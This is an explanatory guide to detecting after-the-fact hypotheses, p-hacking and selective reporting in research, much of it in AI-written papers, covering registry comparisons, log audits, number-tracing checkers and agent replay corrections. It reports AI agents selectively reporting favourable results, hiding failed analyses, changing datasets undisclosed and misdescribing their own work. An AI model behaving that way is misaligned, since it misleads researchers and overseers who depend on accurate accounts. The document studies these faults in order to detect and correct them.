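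An explanation written after the fact can still be true. The following procedure tests whether it does more than redescribe the result.

1. Write down what the explanation forbids. Name the results that would count against it, with a direction and, if possible, a size.
2. Reverse the finding and ask a model to explain the reversed version. If it does this equally well, the original explanation is no evidence for the finding.
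3. Look for contrary data in the files that already exist, including analyses that the paper leaves out.
4. Derive a new prediction and test it on data that played no part in forming the explanation.

The order matters for the first step because an author who has already seen the contrary data can adjust the explanation until it is consistent with every result, as the Gemini agent did with its scattered-light explanation.

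The second step needs a fresh session, because a model that can see the original paper may just repeat its reasoning. It also helps to generate several explanations of each version and have people rate them without knowing which result is real. Another model is a weaker judge than people. *EurekaBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can discover mechanisms, relies on AI judges and lists as a limitation that they may accept confident conclusions without checking that these follow from the mechanism.

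Someone also has to check that the model actually explained the reversed result. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in cells, then edited the data to support a different answer. Agents running on Claude models followed the edited data in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. In most of the runs where they kept it, they never mentioned a conflict.

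Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of why models resist reversed findings. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Their agents were choosing answers, not writing explanations, so this is indirect evidence that a model may resist a reversed finding because it remembers the usual one. A model that does resist should be able to point to independent studies that support the original direction, because its reluctance is not evidence.

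Eulig proposes a version of the third and fourth steps. A checker uses the agent's explanation to predict which group will score higher in a condition that the agent did not use to justify its claim. The checker then looks up the data for that condition or runs the simulation again, and sends the claim to a human if the prediction fails.

This check caught four of Eulig's seven cases. Catching the other three, which were debatable, required a better measure that someone already knew, and none will be available for a new discovery. Eulig designed both checks after finding the cases, so catching all seven is little evidence of how many they would catch elsewhere. Passing the checks also doesn't show that a mechanism is right, because a wrong mechanism can make a correct prediction.

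### The hormonal explanation for the sleep app

The sleep-app paper claims that the app improves memory in women over 50 and gives a hormonal explanation. That explanation might be that falling oestrogen after menopause disturbs sleep, and the app restores the sleep that memory depends on.

This version of the explanation would be wrong if women over 50 gained in memory without sleeping better, or if men of the same age gained as much. The authors also need to specify how much more sleep the women should get, so suppose they commit to at least 30 extra minutes a night. If they respond to each of these points by adding a clause (men have hormonal changes too, and sleep may improve in ways that nobody measured), soon no result could contradict the explanation.

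The second step is to give invented results to a model in a fresh session and have it explain them. It might attribute a benefit in men under 30 to the link between testosterone and deep sleep, and a benefit in younger women to the menstrual cycle. If the results showed that the app harmed memory in women over 50, the model could say that the app's alerts woke people who were already sleeping lightly. The published hormonal explanation fails this step if readers find these explanations about as convincing, though it could still be correct.

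The third step is to check the 19 analyses that the paper left out. Suppose one of them compared sleep time, and women over 50 who used the app slept four minutes longer than those who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 minutes less to 18 minutes more. This interval rules out the 30-minute gain the authors committed to, but it would not have ruled out a 10-minute gain, which is why they had to name a size first. Another omitted analysis might show that men over 50 slept much better with the app but remembered no more than before. That would count against the link between sleep and memory, at least in men.

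If the explanation holds up after all this, it needs a new prediction. Hormone therapy replaces some of the lost oestrogen, so women over 50 who take it should gain less from the app than those who don't. This comparison could mislead, because women who take hormone therapy may differ in other ways, such as their general health. But the original study did not look at hormone therapy, so the explanation can't have been fitted to the result of this comparison.

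The new study should first check that there is an effect to explain. If the app improves memory by half a standard deviation in women over 50, a trial needs about 126 of them to detect the improvement with 80% power. Testing the mechanism would take four times as many, even in the favorable case where hormone therapy removes the benefit completely. A trial would then need about 500 women, half of them on the therapy, to detect the difference in benefit with the same power.

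The explanation also can't be more probable than the effect it explains. On the earlier assumptions, the effect in women over 50 had about an 11% chance of being real. If two other explanations are just as plausible, and only one of the three can be correct, the hormonal one has less than a 4% chance of being correct.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Surprising results are still worth explaining. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite the story of Newton and the apple, in which the observation came first and the theory then explained planets and tides as well. They argue that few major discoveries came from forming a theory before looking at the data, and that economic explanations should be judged partly by the new predictions they make. In Chen's model, theorizing after seeing the data is also the better approach in some fields.

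Models produce explanations easily, which is useful at this stage. An author who asks for several explanations, instead of one story to put in the introduction, can look for a point where their predictions differ and design the next study around it. For the sleep app, the list might look like this.

| Explanation | Women over 50 on hormone therapy | Men who sleep badly |
|---|---|---|
| The app makes up for low oestrogen | Gain less than other women over 50 | Gain little |
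| The app helps anyone who sleeps badly | Gain as much as other women who sleep equally badly | Gain as much as women who sleep equally badly |
| Women over 50 used the app more often | Gain as much as other women who use it equally often | Gain if they use it often |
| The original result was chance | No gain | No gain |

The last row is the most likely explanation in this study, though a model asked to explain a finding may leave it out.

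## Judging a report from the manuscript alone

Reviewers often have only the finished paper. They can compare it with any plan the authors published beforehand and check whether its parts agree with each other, but they can't see an analysis the authors ran and left out. A reader in this position can take six steps.

1. Find a dated plan and compare its outcomes with the reported ones.
2. Count the hypotheses and see how many succeeded.
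3. Check whether the introduction predicts an oddly specific subgroup or interaction.
4. Follow the sample size, metrics and datasets from section to section.
5. See whether the p-values sit just under 0.05.
6. Look for failed analyses and for a count of everything the authors tried.

The first step can show directly that an outcome changed. The signs from the other steps are only reasons for suspicion, since each can have an innocent cause.

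### Comparing the paper with a dated plan

The plan may be a trial registry entry, a preregistration or, for an AI scientist system, an idea file released with the paper. It has to predate the results. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* describes how to make the comparison on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. The researchers used the outcomes labelled "original" rather than "current" wherever they could, because investigators can edit an entry during a trial. They also checked whether investigators had registered each trial after it began.

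Many outcomes that look the same differ in detail. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) lists what a complete outcome definition contains: what investigators measure, the instrument they use, how they turn the measurement into a value for each person, any cutoff, whether the values are continuous or categorical, and when they measure it. A reader can compare outcomes on each of these points, then look for any that disappeared, appeared or moved between primary and secondary.

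*RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a diabetes trial with three mismatches between the registration and the paper. The registered primary outcome is the change in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, but the paper reports the share of patients who got below 7.0% and doesn't disclose the switch. This is the most worrying mismatch, since an author could try several cutoffs and report the best. The trial also enrolled 212 patients instead of 300, which the paper attributes to slow recruitment. The kidney-function threshold for excluding patients moved from 30 to 45 mL/min, which could be a sensible safety decision or a way to drop inconvenient patients, and only the authors could explain it.

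A vague plan can also make an honest paper look inconsistent. In a sample that Ying and colleagues checked, the original registry entries defined only 13% of outcomes completely. The colorectal cancer study puts such cases in a separate category, "imprecise outcome registration", and doesn't count them as switching.

Mismatches are common in trials run by people. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a systematic review of 27 studies in which the median rate of discrepancies in primary outcomes was 31%. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* reports switching in 18% of registered trials, with about half of those switches being minor. If an AI-written paper has a mismatch, the reader should treat the new outcome as exploratory, but given these rates, the mismatch doesn't make the paper worse than a typical clinical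 trial.

Often no plan exists because preregistration is only beginning to appear in machine learning (Dong, 2026, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*).

### Language models that find switched outcomes

Reviewers rarely check plans by hand. In a survey that Cummins and colleagues cite, only 34% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at registry information in the previous two years. Language models can do much of this checking cheaply.

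For each of 150 clinical trials, Ying and colleagues had OpenAI models compare the original registry entry with the latest version, which includes posted results. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find registered outcomes that later went missing | 195 of 203 (96%) |
| Find outcomes that investigators added later | 422 of 431 (98%) |
| Match outcomes that appear in both versions | 821 of 829 (99%) |
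| Detect a change in a matched outcome | 97% of changes found; 95% of flags correct |

The cost was between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model.

The 95% in the last row depends heavily on the sample. Of the 821 matched outcomes, 689 had changed, so a tool that flagged every outcome as changed would have been right 84% of the time. The published figures imply that the models flagged about 35 of the 132 unchanged outcomes, or roughly a quarter. Many of the real changes were also harmless, because the investigators had only described the outcome more fully. The models are very good at detecting missing or new outcomes, but a person still needs to read each change they flag.

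The comparison was also easier than one with a journal article, because both versions were entries in the same registry. An article may describe an outcome in different words or report it only in a supplement. RegCheck, the free tool that Cummins and colleagues built, compares registrations with papers and shows the passages each verdict is based on. If it can't find a registered outcome in the paper, it returns "insufficient evidence" instead of marking the outcome as dropped. Its developers say it did well in informal testing, but they have not yet published accuracy figures. Neither team reports a test on the idea files of AI scientist systems.

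### Every hypothesis succeeded

A paper in which every hypothesis succeeded may have left out the ones that failed. Suppose a paper tests five separate hypotheses with 80% power each. Even if all five were true, all five tests would succeed only 33% of the time (0.8^5). If each hypothesis had a 50% chance of being true, all five tests would succeed 1.4% of the time.

All of a paper's hypotheses can succeed for innocent reasons. The study may have been very large and its predictions safe, since with 99% power five true hypotheses would all succeed 95% of the time. Overlapping outcomes also tend to succeed together. But agents that aren't pushed towards success evidently report plenty of disappointing results. OmniScientist's agents, and the coding agents given neutral instructions in the immigration experiment, supported their hypotheses in fewer than half of their runs. Uniform success is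 little use as a sign when a paper has only one hypothesis, as the sleep-app paper does.

### An oddly specific prediction

The sleep-app paper predicts a benefit in women over 50, but the study enrolled 240 adults of both sexes and various ages. Authors who expected the benefit only in that group would have recruited mainly women over 50. They might have included the others for comparison, but then the paper should test whether the benefit differs between the groups. A mismatch between the prediction and the design is better evidence of a post hoc hypothesis than the specificity of the prediction.

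When an honest paper predicts an effect in a specific subgroup, it is usually because an earlier study found the same pattern, and the introduction should cite that study. A plausible theory isn't enough to show that the prediction came before the results, because a language model can write one for almost any subgroup. The evidence that such predictions are a sign of post hoc hypotheses is indirect. Two of Kawahara's three chatbots turned to sex or age after the main test failed, but his demonstration doesn't show how often honest papers make equally specific predictions.

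### Sample sizes, metrics or datasets that change

If the methods section mentions 10,000 test examples and a results table is based on 1,000, the authors may have chosen the subset after seeing the scores, or they may have run out of computing time or lost data. Both of the AI scientist systems that Luo and colleagues tested sometimes changed the dataset without disclosing the change.

They also tested whether the systems choose whichever metric makes the results look better. The task had two equally valid accuracy metrics, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. The researchers corrupted some test labels so that one metric would come out lower than the other. They varied which metric the prompt listed first, and ran each combination ten times.

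Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order in which the measures were listed. When the shape measure came first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where the shape measure was the less favorable one. When the color measure came first, it usually reported both. Version 2 of The AI Scientist reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead, such as the F1 score or the training loss. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system was choosing the more favorable measure. A changed metric in an AI-written paper is therefore a good reason to ask what happened to the original one, but fairly weak evidence that the system chose the metric for its results.

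Disclosing a change can make it harmless. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a scientist chooses the hypothesis for each round of automated research. In its astronomy study, the definition of a nearby galaxy changed from a redshift below 0.03 during model development to one below 0.05 in the final evaluation. The paper gives both values, so readers can take the change into account.

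### P-values just under 0.05

A planned test of a real effect usually gives a p-value well below the threshold. The table shows how often a significant result would fall between 0.04 and 0.05 in four situations, assuming independent tests.

| How the significant result arose | Share with p between 0.04 and 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Planned test of a real effect, 80% power | 3% |
| Planned test of a real effect, 50% power | 7% |
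| Lowest p-value of 20 tests, no real effect | 13% |
| Single test, no real effect | 20% |

One p-value of 0.045 is weak evidence, since a small study of a real effect will sometimes produce one. Several in the same paper are much harder to explain. Even three searches, each through 20 useless analyses, would all yield such a value only about 0.2% of the time. More likely, someone adjusted each analysis until its p-value fell below 0.05, so this pattern is better evidence of p-hacking than of HARKing. Checking for it would miss the sleep-app paper, whose p-value is 0.02.

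This is an argument from arithmetic, and it doesn't establish how often p-values cluster in AI-written papers.

### No failed analyses

Most studies include something that didn't work, so a paper that reports no failures has probably left some out. But the authors may have had too little space or run only one analysis. Papers with no reported failures are also common in good journals. *Hidden*, an article on poor transparency in research reporting, cites a review of 67 trials published in the top five medical journals in 2021. The papers reported only 58.2% of the outcomes specified in advance and added an average of 5.3 others without disclosing the additions.

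Some evidence suggests that these omissions depend on results. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a 2024 study of stroke trials that linked negative findings to omitted outcomes and positive findings to added ones. The OmniScientist software, by contrast, removes failures from its papers by design, so their absence reveals little about the individual study.

An author can admit a minor failure and hide a major one, so a count of the attempts is more useful than a mention of one failure. The *DiscoveryAgent* paper states that the system trained 190 model configurations in the astronomy study. It also reports that a genetic finding in immune cells did not replicate in another cell type. Even so, the biologist who worked with the system found that it often ran large numbers of tests and emphasized the results that passed strict filters, when it should have presented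 the work as exploratory.

Several of these signs can have the same innocent cause. A small study written up as a short paper may have one hypothesis, a p-value near the threshold and no room to report failures, so these three signs are not independent evidence in such a paper.

### What a flag is worth

Luo and colleagues measured how well a language model can detect faults in AI-written papers. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 cases, half with the fault and half without, from projects by Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist. They inserted some faults by hand because the systems rarely or never produced them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, judged each case both from the paper alone and from the paper with its logs and code. Its instructions named the fault and explained what to look for.

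| Fault | Paper alone: faults caught | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: faults caught | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post hoc selection of results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

Post hoc selection, the fault in the last row, means that a system tried several methods on the test data and reported only the best. Given only the paper, the model flagged 32 of the 100 papers with this fault and 25 of the 100 without it. The difference is seven percentage points (95% confidence interval about −5 to 19), so the model may have been unable to detect selection.

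A flag multiplies the odds that a paper has a fault by the share of faulty papers flagged divided by the share of sound papers flagged. This factor is 0.32 / 0.25, or about 1.3, with the paper alone and 0.67 / 0.27, or about 2.5, with the logs and code. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds by 0.68 / 0.75, or about 0.91, with the paper alone and by 0.33 / 0.73, or about 0.45, with the logs and code.

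| Probability of selection beforehand | Paper alone, flag | Paper alone, no flag | With logs and code, flag | With logs and code, no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 48% | 71% | 31% |
| 20% | 24% | 18% | 38% | 10% |

Nobody knows the right starting probability for AI-written papers. Both values fall within the 15% to 69% range that studies of human research found for HARKing per paper or project, though those studies measured a somewhat different practice.

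When the model is given only the paper, its verdict barely changes the probability that the reporting was selective. A reader who starts at 20% ends up at 24% after a flag and 18% without one. When the model is also given the logs and code, a clean verdict is fairly reassuring, but at a 20% starting probability most flags are still false, so an editor who rejected every flagged paper would reject more honest papers than selective ones.

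These numbers apply to one model and two systems. They could also differ for human experts, whom Luo and colleagues didn't test.

Luo and colleagues' report of their experiment contains a mistake that a reader can find without logs. They state that the logs and code improved accuracy with p < 10^-7 for each of the four faults. For post hoc selection, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%, or from 107 to 140 correct verdicts out of 200. The Fisher's exact test they describe gives a p-value of about 0.001 for those counts. The improvement is still convincing. Recomputing a statistic from a paper's own tables is quick and can reveal errors like this one, but it can't reveal post hoc selection.

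### Whether newer models change these figures

A better model can't recover information that the paper doesn't contain. If an agent would write the same text after one analysis as after 20, no reader could tell the two papers apart. Newer models should therefore improve results from logs and code much more than results from the paper alone.

Queen and colleagues provide some support for this. They took 50 claims from the final report of each of three research systems and altered 25 to make the results look better. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, then looked for the altered claims. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of its flags that were correct. The maximum score is 1.

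With DiscoveryAgent's full records, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965. With only the reports, it scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent and 0.135 and 0.315 for the other two systems. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the low report-only scores mean the model found only a small share of the alterations.

The 0.965 would greatly change the figures in the earlier table if it carried over to post hoc selection. That score is consistent with catching 96.5% of faults and raising false alarms in 3.5% of sound cases, so a flag would raise a 20% probability to 87%. This is probably too optimistic, because a selectively reported result doesn't contradict any number in the records, as an altered claim does. DiscoveryAgent also keeps unusually well-organized records, and auditors did worse with other systems' records. In one case, the altered report omitted a warning that the agent had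 used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. That is close to the fault Luo and colleagues studied, and all three audits missed it although the evidence was in the files.

People also struggle to find errors without the right records. Queen and colleagues inserted errors into a paper based on one of their system's runs and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each. The four who could also question an AI auditor with access to the full records found an average of 3.5. This difference is large, although the groups were very small.

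Claims about how well newer auditors detect defects are meaningful only with a false-alarm rate. In one of Dong's experiments, an auditor that read scientific code eight times caught 88% of the defective programs but also flagged 69% of the correct ones. A flag therefore multiplied the odds of a defect by about 1.3, the same as in Luo and colleagues' paper-only test, where the detection rate was 32%. Rewording the task to focus on the step the program was meant to carry out lowered the detection rate to 73% and the false-alarm rate to 36%, which raised the factor to about 2.

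Dong cites studies that give an idea of how accurately AI models find errors in research papers and statistical code. Son and colleagues (2025) found that no model caught more than 21.1% of serious errors in manuscripts, and at most 6.1% of a model's flags were correct. In a 2026 study by Chelate and Heuer, AI reviewers of statistical scripts caught nearly all the planted flaws but also flagged between 17% and 50% of the correct scripts.

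Presentation can also mislead AI reviewers, a weakness that Ananya (2026) covers in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

Before screening papers with a chatbot, a reader can estimate its false-alarm rate by running it on papers whose results they have already compared with a detailed plan and found faithful to it. If the chatbot flags half of these for HARKing, a flag on a new paper at most doubles the odds of HARKing, even if the chatbot never misses a real case.

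## Reconstructing the order of events from logs and code

An auditor can often use the idea file, code and trace log from an AI-run study to work out whether a hypothesis came before or after the result that supports it, even if the manuscript leaves this out. If the auditor can still run the agent, they can also test how it would have behaved with different data.

### The audit in six steps

1. Find the earliest recorded plan, and note when the agent first opened the data.
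2. List every analysis the agent ran, including those that crashed and those it abandoned.
3. For each hypothesis in the paper, find where it first appears in the records and when the agent first saw a relevant result.
4. Match each number in the paper to the run that produced it.
5. Count the analyses missing from the paper.
6. Classify each claim as prespecified, exploratory or undetermined.

The first step requires the earliest version of the plan. If the agent edited its idea file during the study, the file may match the paper only because of those edits. Version control software stores every saved state of a file, so if the project uses it, the first version is easy to recover. Otherwise, the only surviving copy may be a passage in the log where the agent quotes its plan.

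The list of analyses should come from the commands and outputs in the log, because the agent's own summary may be wrong. The count includes every analysis that could have been reported as the main result. If a script crashes before it prints a result and the agent reruns it, that is one analysis. If it prints an estimate before crashing, a changed version counts as a second analysis, because the agent has already seen the estimate.

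In the third step, the auditor should search for the idea as well as the wording, since "older women" and a variable called `f50plus` may refer to the same group. A result counts as seen once it enters the text or images that the agent's language model receives. A chart of the group averages counts if the model has received it, but a p-value in a file that the agent hasn't opened doesn't count yet.

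The agent has to write the script before it can get a result, so the name of a subgroup usually appears in the code shortly before its result. That doesn't make the hypothesis prespecified, because a script that analyses a subgroup doesn't contain a prediction about it.

A claim counts as prespecified only if the records show that the predicted direction and the planned analysis both came before the result. If the records don't show the order, the claim's status is undetermined. Missing evidence of the order isn't evidence of HARKing, but readers should give the claim no more weight than an exploratory one, because nothing shows that it passed a planned test.

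### The sleep-app log

Suppose the sleep-app agent left a log with numbered entries. The audit might look like this.

| Step | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Earliest plan | Entry 3 predicts better memory in adults and names one main test. The agent opens the data at entry 6. |
| Analyses run | The log contains 23 script runs. Three crashed before printing anything and the agent reran them, which leaves 20 analyses. |
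| Hypothesis and result | The main test (p = 0.41) is at entry 8 and the result for women over 50 (p = 0.02) at entry 24. The first prediction about women over 50 is in the draft introduction, at entry 33. |
| Numbers | The p-value of 0.02 comes from the run that the paper describes. |
| Missing analyses | The paper omits 19 of the 20, including the main test. |
| Classification | The claim about women over 50 is exploratory. The hormonal explanation also first appears at entry 33, and no analysis tested it. |

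The audit also recovers a prespecified claim that the app improves memory in adults, which failed its test and does not appear in the paper.

Suppose the paper states that the authors decided in advance to exclude anyone who opened the app fewer than five times. The plan at entry 3 doesn't mention this rule, but the script for the main test applies it. Between the two, the agent printed a summary of the data. If the log preserves that summary and it contains no memory scores, the agent chose the rule without seeing how it would affect the result. If the log contains only the words "data loaded", the claim is undetermined, because a reader can't tell whether the agent saw the scores before choosing the rule.

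### A project record with an abandoned first study

*Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (Alexander Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose records suit this kind of audit. The system keeps its plans, review scores and discussions in plain text files, and it adds new comments without overwriting earlier ones.

In their example, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash developed a fast way to reconstruct maps of sea-surface temperature. It also tested whether the method could forecast temperatures. A rule recorded beforehand required the forecasts to beat three simpler methods by a significant margin. The forecasts failed to do this at all four time horizons, and the paper reports the failure prominently.

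The agent first completed a whole study on synthetic data, and then a person told it to start again with real observations. The second hypothesis failed its review twice before the agent could proceed. Chen and colleagues disclose all of this in a separate part of the paper about the system, but the part that presents the results doesn't mention the first study, and an auditor who opened only the second study's files would have missed it. The first study's analyses can't have suggested a pattern in the real temperatures, so they don't weaken the forecasting result. They would count among the analyses tried for a claim about the method's speed or accuracy, because either study could have supported that claim.

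The team also had the system check its own paper. A program reproduced all 77 numerical claims from the stored results, and another check looked for outdated numbers from the first study or from before a bug fix. The second check is worth copying because outdated numbers come from actual runs and are easy to find in the files. However, nobody outside the team has confirmed these checks, and even if all the numbers are correct, that doesn't show that the agent chose fairly which ones to report.

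### Matching numbers to runs automatically

Matching by hand is slow. The 99 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran through their own program contained an average of 147 checkable numbers each. Searching the agent's files for each number is faster but misses most unsupported numbers. Such a search accepted 87% of them in one sample of papers and 95% in another, because most of them appear somewhere in the files under a different result.

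Their program, a claim-to-evidence checker that uses no language model, also tests whether the number belongs to the result that the paper describes.

1. It takes each number with at least two significant digits from the paper, together with the words around it. For a number in a table, these are the row label, column header and caption.
2. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the same number. It ignores the agent's code, notes and drafts, since a number that the agent merely wrote down is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
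3. It scores each entry by how many words it shares with the claim, and keeps the best score.
4. It repeats the scoring for ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
5. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

If C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set of words attached to the entry, the score is

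|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Suppose the claim has nine words around it and the entry has four. If they share three words, the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or 0.32, which is well above the threshold. If they share only one, the score is 1 / (√12 × √9), or 0.10, and the checker doesn't certify the number.

The decoys, which are numbers known to be wrong, help detect coincidental matches. In a file with hundreds of similar results under similar labels, almost any number in the right range will match some result with a good score. If a decoy scores as well as the reported number, the reported number's match is weak evidence.

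Two examples from the study show how the checker differs from a plain search. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the agent's files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The score was 0.38, no decoy matched it, and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its methods, a number that appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11. Human annotators agreed that the number did not come from the result in question.

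The annotators labelled 211 numerical results without seeing the checker's verdicts. The checker certified 85 of them, and the annotators judged 78 of those traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). On papers that the researchers had set aside for a final test, they judged 27 of 29 certified results traceable. The annotators were members of the research team, but two of them labelled 48 results separately and agreed on 94%.

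The checker is reliable when it certifies a number, but it could certify only an estimated 23% of all the results in the papers. An uncertified result is not necessarily false, since the annotators traced 80 of the 126 labelled results that the checker left uncertified.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 of the traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but scored it just too low to count as a match, usually because the sentence reported several numbers and contained many unrelated words. In six, the results were so similar that the decoys matched equally well, and in the other 18, a wrong entry scored higher than the right one. These misses come from flaws in the matching method and the agent's labels, and have little to do with honesty.

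A language model can help with the remainder. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. Both methods accepted 52 of the labelled numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, and 51 of those 52 were traceable. A sensible order is to run the checker first, have a model sort the numbers it could not certify, and leave the doubtful cases to a person.

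The checker would not help with the sleep-app paper. It would skip p = 0.02 because that number has only one significant digit. If the paper had given 0.021, the checker might well certify it, because the number comes from the analysis of women over 50. Certification also gives no information about the other 19 analyses, so it can replace only the fourth step of the audit. The checker ignores whole numbers too, so it can't catch a paper that reports ten runs when the agent did nine.

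### Replaying the agent on other samples

A log records what an agent did with one dataset. To find out whether the agent's choice of analysis depended on the results, an auditor needs to know what it would have done if the results had been different. The auditor can't learn this about a human researcher, but an agent can start again from the same instructions with no memory of its first attempt.

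*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) uses this to estimate how selectively an agent behaves and correct its p-value.

1. Save the agent's final analysis, its code and its p-value.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, without using any row twice, and run the saved code on each.
3. Sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at least as low as the original, and unfavourable ones.
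4. Restart the agent on subsamples from both groups with its original instructions, and let it choose its own analysis.
5. Have each restarted agent describe its analysis, then show it the original description and record whether the two match.

Let p be the original p-value, a the share of favourable subsamples where the agent chooses the original analysis again, and b the same share for unfavourable subsamples. The corrected p-value is

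pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, a equals b and the p-value stays the same. Suppose the sleep-app agent chose women over 50 in 30% of favourable subsamples and 2% of unfavourable ones. Its p-value of 0.02 would become 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0196), or 0.23. The selection multiplier is the ratio of the corrected p-value to the original, here about 12.

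To test the method, the researchers simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect and asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". About 5% of the p-values should have been below 0.05, but GPT-6-Luna reported one below that threshold for 97 of 99 datasets, and the share across four recent agents ranged from 54% to 98%. After the replay correction, 5.1% of GPT-6-Luna's findings remained significant. On data from three published economics studies, with a treatment that could not have had an effect, the correction reduced the share of significant findings from 97% to 5.9%.

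Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but this wasn't enough because they chose which tests to include in the correction after seeing the data.

The replay correction makes real effects harder to detect. When the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a single planned test found the effect in 79% of datasets, while the replay test found a significant result in about half. Researchers who can write down the analysis beforehand will therefore usually do better than those who correct for selection afterwards.

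Gunsilius and colleagues also applied the method to a classic economics study. In 1994, David Card and Alan Krueger published survey data from 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and in neighbouring Pennsylvania. They compared the change in employment in one state with the change in the other, a design called difference-in-differences. Gunsilius and colleagues gave the agents the data, the question and the design, and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" that the agents could justify.

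GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when that analysis looked statistically favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis whatever the subsample showed, so its p-value would need little or no correction. Because agents given the same data and request can differ in how selective they are, an auditor can't apply one model's multiplier to another.

The second application used the immigration data that Alizadeh and colleagues had given to their coding agents. GPT-6-Luna worked for an imaginary pro-immigration think tank that wanted to lead a policy brief with the most compelling finding. The agent ran the same regression on six measures of support for welfare and reported the result for government responsibility for the unemployed (p = 0.0123). On replay, it chose this analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. The multiplier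 was 2.42, and the corrected p-value was 0.0299.

The finding therefore remained significant. A Bonferroni correction for six tests would have raised the p-value to 0.074, so an auditor who could only count the analyses in the log would have concluded that the finding was not significant. Bonferroni is probably too strict here, since the six answers come from the same respondents, but the replay result also depends on assumptions, and its subsamples contained only 16 of the 46 countries.

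One assumption of the method is that the agent behaves on small subsamples much as it does on the full data. In most of the simulations, a subsample contained 10% of the data. For the sleep app, that would be 24 people, perhaps six of them women over 50. No agent could sensibly analyse a subgroup that small, so the method needs a much larger study.

The agent also has to choose the original analysis often enough to measure. For 19 of the 99 simulated datasets with no effect, none of the restarted agents chose it, so the researchers could not estimate a correction. The method also takes many replays, up to 640 per dataset in these tests. Finally, the original instructions must be independent of the data. If a person saw early results and then asked an assistant to examine the results for women, replaying the assistant will not reproduce that person's choice.

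The most problematic assumption for an audit is what Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent", which requires the agent to run the analysis it claims to run and to judge correctly whether two analyses match. The agents in *Into the Unknown* often misdescribed their own work, so an auditor should have another model or a person compare the analyses, using the code as well as the descriptions.

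### Resampling the analyses with Agentic Bootstrap

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) introduces Agentic Bootstrap, which draws new analyses of the same data. An ordinary bootstrap instead draws new samples from the data to see how much an estimate varies.

They too used the immigration question. They gave 60 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 a persona that was for immigration, against it, or neutral, with 20 runs for each. Each run tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds, for about 6,000 in total. Another model reviewed each analysis for serious errors, and 4,392 remained.

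A reported result can be judged against the distribution of results from these analyses. Each result is a z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, and is significant if it is beyond about 2 in either direction. The middle 95% of results fell between −5.3 and 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly negative conclusion or a positive one, depending on choices that the reviewing model accepted.

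This range, the 95% Agentic Bootstrap interval, contains 95% of the conclusions that these agents reached. It is not a confidence interval, though it is easy to misread as one, and it does not have a 95% chance of containing the true effect. If all the analyses share a flaw, such as a badly worded survey question, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true effect.

The accompanying m-value ("multiverse value") measures how unusual a reported result is among the agents' analyses. It is twice the share of those analyses that are at least as extreme in the same direction. One human team's estimate was highly significant, with a z-statistic of −12.2, but its m-value was 0.03, meaning that only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were at least as strongly negative.

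| Method | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary p-value | The analysis | The data, in imagined repetitions of the study |
| Replay correction | The agent and its instructions | The data, and with them the agent's choice of analysis |
| Agentic Bootstrap | The data | The analysis |

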